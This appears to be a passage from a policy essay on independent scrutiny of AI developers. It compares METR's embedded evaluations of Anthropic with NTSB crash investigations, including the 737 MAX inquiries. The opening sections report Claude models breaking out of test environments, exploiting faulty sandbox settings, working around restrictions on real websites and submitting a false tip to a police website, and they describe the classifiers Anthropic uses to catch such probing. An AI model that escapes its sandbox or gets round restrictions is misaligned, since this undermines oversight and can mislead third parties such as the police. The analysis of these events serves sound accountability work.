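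Anthropic's more reassuring conclusions are harder to check. It calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models never strayed from their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. It adds that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, that Claude never tried to hide evidence, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Most of these are negative findings, so their reliability depends on how thorough the search was, and one published transcript can't support them for all four incidents. The cause is also open to question. Anthropic and its partner share responsibility for the internet connection, and an outside investigator would want the partner's account of the misunderstanding.

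Anthropic has since changed its testing. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (an automated filter) that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes. In the tests that used its own sandbox, the software that isolates a model from other systems, it found no model that had broken through to outside resources. It did find that models had exploited faulty sandbox settings, but none of these faults led to outside systems being compromised.

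A second group of incidents occurred outside hacking exercises. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic detected this about two months later and, as with the breaches, investigated its own model.

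Anthropic and the police agree on the basic facts but judge them differently. Anthropic called the impact of the website incidents minimal, although it took them seriously enough to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. Anthropic is probably right about the impact in this case, since the tip ended up marked as spam, but that was luck. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person, and for two months nobody at Anthropic could have warned them. A company's own judgment of how quickly it responded also carries little weight.

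### METR's unpublished investigation

In a July proposal, METR had described the access it would want for an investigation of this kind. According to The Decoder's summary, it wanted to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, to have complete transcripts or test environments, and to interview staff. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

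METR does not appear to have published any findings on Anthropic's incidents as of 5 December 2026. Its *Updates* list of publications contained nothing on them on 23 November, and its home page on 5 December featured the OpenAI investigation but no Anthropic equivalent. Less than three months have passed since the agreement, so by METR's own estimate the lack of published findings is not suspicious. But it means nobody outside Anthropic has publicly checked how the company searched the 481 million transcripts, or whether a different search would have found more. At OpenAI, METR's second dataset held only about 30% of the relevant agent activity, which the investigators discovered because they had insisted on measuring what was missing.

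### Embedded evaluation and its terms

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR tried this on a small scale at Anthropic early in 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a larger team there, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for this work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data.

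Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had brought six METR employees into its offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Their access was close to an employee's, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

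Publication rights were more contentious than access to desks and laptops. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that outside assessors should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the discussions who said that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

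The companies' main fear was that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said two measures were under discussion: having company employees observe embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

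Both measures can hinder an investigation. Staff are less likely to tell an evaluator that a manager ignored a warning if a colleague is sitting in to protect trade secrets. The rule against simultaneous work would do little harm if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR, which had people at both companies in mid-August, would have had to choose between finishing the Hugging Face investigation and starting its work at Anthropic. Few organisations can do either kind of work.

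Newer evaluators may have less freedom than METR. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), summarising the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. There is a reasonable case for caution with an organisation that has no record of keeping secrets. But if a company approves the reports of every newcomer, adding evaluators gives the public more reports but not many independent ones. The company also chooses the evaluators.

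METR's terms with Anthropic changed during the autumn. On 1 September it published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, done under an unpaid agreement. In a note on independence, METR (2026) explains that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. The editing is less surprising because METR wrote the text for Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, but readers of the summary cannot identify Anthropic's edits.

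By November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. METR set out this approach in a 14 October post on how it assesses risk. The new terms are better for readers than METR's earlier practice because a disclosed redaction tells them where to be careful. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected this design. METR also decided for itself which removals were important enough to mention, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

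Amodei's promise covers only "key findings", so Anthropic could let an evaluator publish every conclusion unedited, remove most of the supporting evidence, and still keep the promise.

### The October review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report in which it argued that its current models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR received more than the public version and reviewed two sections, on misalignment and on automated research. METR was checking an argument about risk, not explaining a particular failure, so neither review is an incident inquiry. But both test whether close access allows an outsider to disagree with a developer, which an incident inquiry would also need.

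METR published the first on 20 October, about misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion about catastrophic risk as of July, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

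Although both sides call the risk low, their disagreement matters in practice. Good safeguards might continue to work as models improve, but if the models are safe mostly because they are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason for reassurance will weaken as they become more capable.

Access led METR to judge Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version omits the examples behind this judgment, so readers know the hidden evidence is unfavorable but can't tell whether it shows minor lapses or serious failures. Omitting such details would be a severe loss in an incident inquiry, because a missed alert is often part of the cause. In the Hugging Face attack, the most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct were specific ones, such as the on-call staff's advice in June that nobody needed to stop the run.

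METR had reached a similar verdict in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

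Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the expected revision, with an appendix that lets anyone see how they differed. There is no comparable public record of the four rounds of comments on the Hugging Face report. Publishing both versions takes little effort and would let outsiders tell whether a change corrected a fact or softened a judgement.

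### The November assessment of research speed

On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the larger one, METR used about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use to estimate how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny reports that, on well-specified tasks, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

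| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The index combines scores from many tests into one number and is Anthropic's version of a measure that the research group Epoch AI created. A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic's progress was almost twice as fast as before. METR gave two possible reasons why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

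METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although it thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The team was not unanimous about the size of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the estimate that the pace had roughly doubled to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

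In the smaller document, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. This review is the clearest example of what access can add. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

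The public sentence was true, but it would have been just as true of an acceleration of 1.3. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was, or how unsure it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

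Anthropic let METR's review include the private wording, though it could have used its redaction rights to keep it out. This is decent evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, as OpenAI did when it let METR contradict it about the agents' motives.

Anthropic was less willing to release the evidence behind METR's main estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

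The public evidence alone is therefore not enough to support METR's headline estimate. The benchmark results in the table are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on about a doubling after seeing other material, and outsiders have to rely on its judgment of how much weight that material deserves. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

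### Parliament's request for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete report by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction.

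On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the findings were serious. But she said Anthropic could not share the redacted material because it was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this one reason for all the redactions, without addressing them individually. She accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

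Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety. As of 5 December the request was still open. Byrne's letters ask for the report but do not order Anthropic to produce it, unlike the subpoena the US Federal Trade Commission has served on the company over possible consumer protection violations.

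### Trade secrets and verification

Anthropic's case for the redactions is better than a general appeal to commercial confidentiality. METR was studying how AI speeds up AI research, and detailed evidence on that could easily include which uses of AI work best, how much they help and what Anthropic has learned about training its next models. If rapid, AI-driven progress is dangerous, as Amodei argued in September when he called for companies to "pace the frontier", publishing this material would increase the danger because competitors could copy the methods. An organisation worried about acceleration therefore has a reason to withhold it even if it doesn't care about profit.

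Leaks are also a realistic concern. METR works with several competing developers. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Sharing the material with a parliamentary committee would add more people and computers from which it could leak. Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily. If inviting an evaluator meant losing control over its most valuable research, Anthropic would probably share much less, and so would other companies that were deciding whether to invite anyone. The public would then lose METR's conclusions as well as the evidence.

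These arguments justify keeping some material out of a public report, but not letting the company under assessment decide alone what to withhold. Anthropic benefits from protecting its secrets, but it also benefits if nobody can dispute a flattering interpretation of the evidence or find an alarming one that METR missed. An outsider who sees only the redaction can't tell which interest it served. Reuters' source made much the same point about the overlap between intellectual property and risk.

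Anthropic's redactions are a bigger problem because the evidence was, as METR acknowledged, ambiguous. If the redacted data had clearly supported one conclusion, a trustworthy summary would have been nearly as good as the data. A second group with the same access is most likely to reach a different conclusion when capable researchers disagree about what the data mean, so the redactions prevent independent interpretation where it would be most useful.

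Confidential disclosure would preserve most of what Anthropic wants to protect. White does not explain in the letter why showing the report to the committee in confidence would be unsafe. If Anthropic objects that politicians are not equipped to hold such material, it could offer the report to the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on the safety and security of its models. The institute could then tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted passages after a fixed period, since details of research methods from October 2026 will lose much of their commercial value as competitors catch up. Neither step would let the public check the estimate today, but either would end the present arrangement, in which METR is the only outside body known to have seen the evidence and Anthropic decides who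 else may see it.

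## Manufacturers inside crash investigations, and the Boeing 737 MAX

METR works inside AI companies with their permission and on terms they accept. US crash investigators also depend on the companies they investigate, but the NTSB runs the inquiry and decides whether the manufacturer can take part.

### How the party system works

After a major accident, the NTSB's investigator-in-charge chooses which organisations to admit as parties. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) restricts the choice to organisations whose staff, activities or products played a part in the accident and that can send qualified technical people. In practice these are mostly airlines, manufacturers, suppliers, maintenance firms and pilots' unions. In an aviation case, only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has a right to take part. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants may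 not take part, and a company should avoid sending anyone directly involved in the accident.

Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. Under its terms, a party must follow the directions of NTSB staff and may not withhold anything relevant. Representatives also certify that they are there to help with safety and not to prepare for a lawsuit. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings, including any that its lawyers consider privileged, whereas OpenAI had no such duty to METR.

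The investigator-in-charge then splits the work among groups that each document one aspect of the accident. An NTSB investigator chairs each group, and the parties supply specialists. A manufacturer's engineer might identify a damaged component or explain what a recorded value means, but has to tell the chair before telling anyone at the company. The group writes shared notes, which all members sign before leaving the scene. Anyone who still disagrees signs too, and writes the objection into the notes.

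An airline and a manufacturer often have opposite interests, so each has a reason to notice what the other leaves out. Defenders of the system speak of a universal conflict of interest (Salon, 1999). This check is useful for wreckage that everyone can see but much weaker for documents that only one party knows about. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996, Boeing told the NTSB that it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre tank. Boeing had studied such vapour in military versions of the 747, but the airline and the unions could hardly ask for a study they had never heard of.

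The chair of each group later writes a factual report. Group members can comment on it and raise disagreements at a technical review meeting, but they have no veto. The parties have no part in the next stage, when NTSB staff analyse the evidence and draft the final report. The board's five members then vote on the probable cause at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them.

Each party can still propose findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations in writing, and should send copies to the other parties. The NTSB puts these submissions in the public docket, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. Anyone can therefore compare the conclusions Boeing proposed with those the board reached.

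Only the NTSB may release findings until the board adopts its report. Parties may not offer the public their own analysis, although they may share information internally with staff who need it to fix a safety problem. The NTSB's reason is that speaking "with one voice" makes an investigation more credible. But a party with good grounds for thinking the investigators are wrong may have to wait a year or more to say so in public.

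The NTSB can also publish a company's trade secrets and other confidential commercial information when it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. The company gets at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment, but it cannot block publication by refusing consent, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could do so with METR's reports.

### Why the board needs the parties

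The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. Fewer than 100 of its staff investigate aviation cases, according to the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall doubted that the board could finish its investigations in a reasonable time without the parties' help unless it had far more resources.

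A larger budget would only partly solve the problem. The engineers who wrote an aircraft's flight-control software usually know it best, and no agency can employ an equivalent team for every aircraft in service. The NTSB also wants manufacturers present so that they learn of dangerous defects early and can begin to fix them.

Legal powers cannot fully replace this help. The NTSB can enter an accident site, take wreckage and records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. It alone decides how to test the evidence. But an investigator has to know roughly what to ask for and understand the answer. Kahl (2001) complains in *The Book Shelf*, a review for an air-disaster group, that investigators who rely on the parties must "ask the right question" to get relevant information.

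### RAND's study of the party system

By the late 1990s the NTSB faced growing criticism for relying on companies that crash victims were likely to sue. Hall, then its chairman, commissioned a study from RAND, a non-profit research institute. The board paid $400,000 for it, according to Aviation Week's *The Safety Board Study*. Researchers at RAND's Institute for Civil Justice used quantitative and qualitative methods to review the agency's practices, and published the full results in *Safety in the Skies* (2000). They did not measure whether the board reached different conclusions when a manufacturer took part.

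Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well under most circumstances, despite inherent conflicts of interest that could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity. They were at least as worried about the NTSB itself. They found that too little training, poor equipment and facilities, and weak control of information seriously threatened its ability to lead investigations and form expert teams.

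The two problems make each other worse. An investigator who understands an aircraft's systems can test a manufacturer's explanation, while one who doesn't has to choose between competing explanations from companies with money at stake. The same conflict of interest therefore does more harm when the investigator lacks that understanding. It also tends to matter most in complicated accidents, where outsiders find the technical arguments hardest to follow.

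RAND strongly recommended that the NTSB draw more on impartial experts from government laboratories and universities. Under the proposal, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (January 2007), the NTSB would first survey the expertise of federal laboratories, universities and independent companies, then sign formal agreements with them. Academics and private consultants would join the party process itself instead of analysing an occasional component from outside. According to Kahl, RAND also suggested letting crash claimants and their lawyers petition the board to reconsider a case when a lawsuit turned up new evidence.

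By 2007 the NTSB had adopted the easier half of the advice about outside experts. It had formal agreements with NASA, worked closely with several Defense Department laboratories, and routinely consulted academics, sometimes asking them to analyse data. But the Congressional Research Service found that these experts still mostly played a supporting role and participated less than manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions. The NTSB's guidance for parties also keeps outside consultants off investigative groups except in extremely rare cases.

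The NTSB also made poor progress on training. It opened an academy, but government auditors estimated that it used the available classrooms less than 10% of the time in the 2005 financial year. NTSB staff made up less than a fifth of the students. For 2006, the agency expected to get 97% of its staff training from other providers. The academy did little to reduce the NTSB's dependence on the parties' expertise.

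RAND's concern about influence also persisted. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus aircraft, crashed in New York. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former NTSB chairman, said that the airline and Airbus both put intense pressure on board members over the wording of the final report. She maintained that such lobbying had delayed investigations but had not yet changed a result. The board did reorder the causes its staff had proposed, which helped American Airlines and hurt Airbus by giving more weight to the design of the rudder controls and less to the airline's pilot training. Two members dissented. The change had a possible innocent explanation, that the new order better matched the new recommendations, but the lobbying made this harder for outsiders to believe.

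### Enforcement against Tesla and Boeing

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The NTSB admitted Tesla as a party to its investigation, but the company also gave its own account of the crash. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) dates Tesla's first statement to 27 March, the same day the NTSB sent two investigators to the scene.

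Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, warned Elon Musk by telephone on 6 April, after Tesla had published crash data. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation. Around 10 April Tesla issued another statement, which Sumwalt considered incomplete and speculative about the cause. The next day, he told Musk that Tesla was no longer a party, and he confirmed this in a letter of 12 April (NTSB, 2018).

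Tesla announced that it had withdrawn, and *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that it did so to pre-empt its removal. Tesla argued that the agreement hurt public safety by stopping it from releasing information about Autopilot, according to *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash* (Business Insurance). The NTSB said that its rules do not bar urgent safety measures, as *Tesla kicked out of NTSB investigation* (ISHN, 2018) reports. If so, companies could still warn drivers, which makes Tesla's objection less serious. Tesla had also mainly used its statements to blame the driver. The board's 2020 report explained more fully that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang did not react, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him and he relied too much on the system.

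Boeing's breach came after a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later, and the NTSB reminded it of the rules in March. On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, a senior vice president, gave reporters unpublished information and speculated about possible causes. In a letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB wrote that some of what she said was either inaccurate or unknown to the investigators (NTSB, 2024). Anything unknown to the investigators was worse than a leak, because Boeing had told journalists something it had not told the NTSB.

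Lund also portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who had worked on the door plug. The NTSB replied that it was looking for the probable cause and did not assign blame. A week earlier, Boeing's chief engineer had said that an incident on a Southwest Airlines aircraft had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, although investigators had not ruled out either. Boeing apologised for some of its comments at the briefing, according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*.

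| | Tesla, April 2018 | Boeing, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Party status | Revoked for the Mountain View crash; kept in two other Tesla investigations | Kept |
| What the company lost | Its place in the investigation, early access to some evidence, the right of a party to file proposed findings | Access to information the NTSB produced, the right to question other participants at the August hearing |
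| What the NTSB could still do | Subpoena records and witnesses | Subpoena records and witnesses, and hold Boeing to all its duties as a party |

The NTSB still expected Tesla to answer requests for data after expelling it, according to Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe*. But expulsion also left Tesla free to share information that could influence public opinion, as Korosec points out. The NTSB instead kept Boeing as a party and removed the benefits of that status, so Boeing was still bound by its duties, including the ban on releasing information. This seems the better sanction for a company that wants to talk publicly. The NTSB also reported the breach to the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024).

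Losing access matters because the other penalties are weak. In 2022 the largest civil fine the NTSB could impose for a violation of its accident-investigation rules was $1,850, a negligible sum for either company. Manufacturers value early access to evidence more, because they want to learn quickly whether their other products are dangerous and what they may face in court.

Investigators cannot obtain records that do not exist, even with access and subpoena power. Before the blowout, someone at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug and left out the four bolts that should have secured it. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, told senators in March 2024 that investigators still did not know who did the work, that Boeing could not find a record of it, and that the company's security cameras had recorded over the relevant footage. Rules that require an airline to preserve its records after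 an accident are little help if the manufacturer never made the record.

### Five inquiries into the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Two vanes on the sides of the nose measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In both crashes, that vane gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

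Under Annex 13, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives. Indonesia and Ethiopia led the two crash inquiries, and the NTSB represented the United States in both. Boeing took part in both as a technical adviser to the NTSB, although the investigators in charge had not chosen it. US regulations put such advisers under the NTSB's direction and apply the same ban on releasing information as in a domestic case.

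Three other inquiries looked at how the aircraft came to be in service. In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations about how manufacturers assess the safety of a design. The following month, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported on how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The FAA had convened the panel, but Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, chaired it. The majority staff of the US House transportation committee published its report in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation.

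| Inquiry | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| NTSB recommendations, September 2019 | Boeing's safety tests left out the false alarms that a failed sensor would set off |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Boeing's certification documents did not present MCAS to the FAA as one complete system |
| Indonesia, October 2019 | A badly calibrated replacement sensor, and missing maintenance information from the previous flight |
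| House committee staff, September 2020 | Internal records of what Boeing and the FAA knew, and the commercial pressure on Boeing |
| Ethiopia, December 2022 | How MCAS defeated a second crew after Boeing had issued instructions; alleged electrical defects, which other investigators dispute |

Indonesia's investigators traced the false reading on Lion Air 610 to a second-hand sensor. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, so it read about 21 degrees too high. Lion Air's engineers fitted it in Bali the day before the crash, and the investigators could not establish that they had tested it properly. On the next flight, the pilots had the same trouble that the Lion Air 610 crew would have, but they managed to switch off the automatic trim and land. They did not write down the most important symptoms or how they had dealt with them. The aircraft took off as Lion Air 610 the next morning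 with the fault still present. None of this appeared in Boeing's or the FAA's design records.

The NTSB asked why Boeing had expected pilots to cope with an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing's test pilots had practised responding to one in a simulator, but the simulation did not include the sensor failure that could cause it, so they faced a single problem. The Lion Air pilots also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts about unreliable speed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond did not adequately account for so many alarms at once.

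House staff found that Boeing had evidence against the assumption years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA. Investigators could criticise the assumption from the test design alone, but they needed Boeing's internal records to learn about the 2012 result.

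The committee, which had Congress's subpoena power, obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others. These records show that in 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. An FAA analysis after the Lion Air crash estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Democratic majority's staff produced the report, so its judgements may partly reflect party politics, but the documents it quotes are good evidence regardless of who collected them.

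The technical review panel had a narrower scope and more specialists. It found that Boeing had spread information about MCAS across several documents, which made it hard for regulators to see how powerful the system had become during development. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on the agency's behalf. The panel found signs that some of them had faced undue pressure because of conflicting duties.

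The first three of these reports appeared within about a month of each other and agreed on most of the technical account. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three relied partly on information from Boeing and the FAA, and the NTSB was also helping Indonesia with its investigation. The reports were most useful where their evidence differed. Indonesia had the maintenance history, while the panel concentrated on the certification file.

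### The dispute over Ethiopia's report

Under Annex 13, the country in charge of an investigation sends its draft final report to the other countries that took part and invites comments. If it receives any within 60 days, it must either amend the report to include their substance or, if the commenting country wishes, append them. Appended comments are meant for specific technical points on which the countries could not agree. The country in charge keeps control of its conclusions, but readers should find the objections in the same document.

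A country's view can appear in an appendix to the report, whereas parties' submissions in a domestic US investigation go into the docket alongside it. Appending a view also differs from letting a commenter edit the text, because the country does not have to persuade the investigators to soften a sentence and readers can tell who thinks what.

Ethiopia sent the NTSB a first draft of its report in 2021. The NTSB commented mainly on human factors, which it thought the draft neglected. A revised draft did not satisfy the NTSB, so it wrote longer comments and asked Ethiopia to append them. Ethiopia instead published the final report on 23 December 2022 with a link to the earlier comments. Four days later the NTSB published the longer comments itself. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, had taken part in the inquiry and read out the flight recorders. It objected that its comments were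 missing from the report and put them on its own website.

One dispute was over why the left sensor gave a false reading. Seconds after take-off, its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's stayed at about 15. The recorder also registered a change in the left sensor's heating circuit. Ethiopia attributed the false reading to electrical defects and pointed to earlier faults on the aircraft, which was four months old. The NTSB believed that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It wrote that it had given Ethiopia evidence for this during the investigation, but that Ethiopia left it out of the report.

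A bird strike seems more likely than an electrical fault. The heater reading fits both explanations, because a vane that breaks off takes its heating element with it, and an electrical fault could also affect the heater. But the sudden jump to an extreme angle fits a lost vane well. The NTSB also objected that Ethiopia had not supported its electrical explanation with details, and earlier faults elsewhere on an aircraft are not strong evidence about a particular sensor. MCAS should not have depended on one sensor in either case, but the cause still matters for prevention, because a manufacturing defect in the wiring could affect other aircraft, whereas a bird strike is an ordinary hazard that MCAS should have been able to withstand.

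The dispute over the crew is harder to settle. Ethiopia's investigators wrote in their probable cause that MCAS had made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but wanted to add that the crew had used the electric trim inadequately and failed to manage thrust. The pilots had left the engines at take-off power, and the aircraft flew so fast that the air pressing on its tail made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The NTSB also wanted the report to list the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor. Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions about this kind of failure four months before the crash. The BEA thought that the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed even before MCAS first activated.

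In 2019 the NTSB had criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond correctly amid several alarms, but in 2022 it wanted the probable cause to mention that these pilots had not. The two views are consistent, because a designer shouldn't count on a recovery just because it is possible. A report that emphasises the crew's response will probably lead airlines to concentrate on training, while one that emphasises the design puts the onus on the manufacturer to make sure that an ordinary crew can survive the fault. The best report would have included both, with more attention to the crew's actions than Ethiopia gave them.

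Both sides had a stake in the findings. The Ethiopian state owns Ethiopian Airlines, so its investigators had a reason to avoid criticising the airline's pilots and training. The NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft, and Boeing was its technical adviser. France had less at stake in Boeing's reputation, and if anything its industry stood to gain from criticism of Boeing, since Airbus has its headquarters in Toulouse. France's BEA agreed that the report neglected the crew, which makes it less likely that the NTSB was merely protecting an American manufacturer.

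In January 2023 the NTSB published further objections to the final report. ICAO could not force Ethiopia to append the comments, and anyone who downloads only the official report still gets an outdated version of the NTSB's comments. The NTSB and the BEA could make their disagreement public because each had its own technical staff, website and access to the evidence. A country with only the draft report and a right to comment would have found it much harder to challenge Ethiopia's account.

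## The Deepwater Horizon blowout and its many inquiries

At least six major inquiries examined the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Unlike the 737 MAX inquiries, which mostly covered different questions from one another, several of these tried to explain the same failure and reached different conclusions about why a safety device on the seabed had not sealed the well.

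### The well and its barriers

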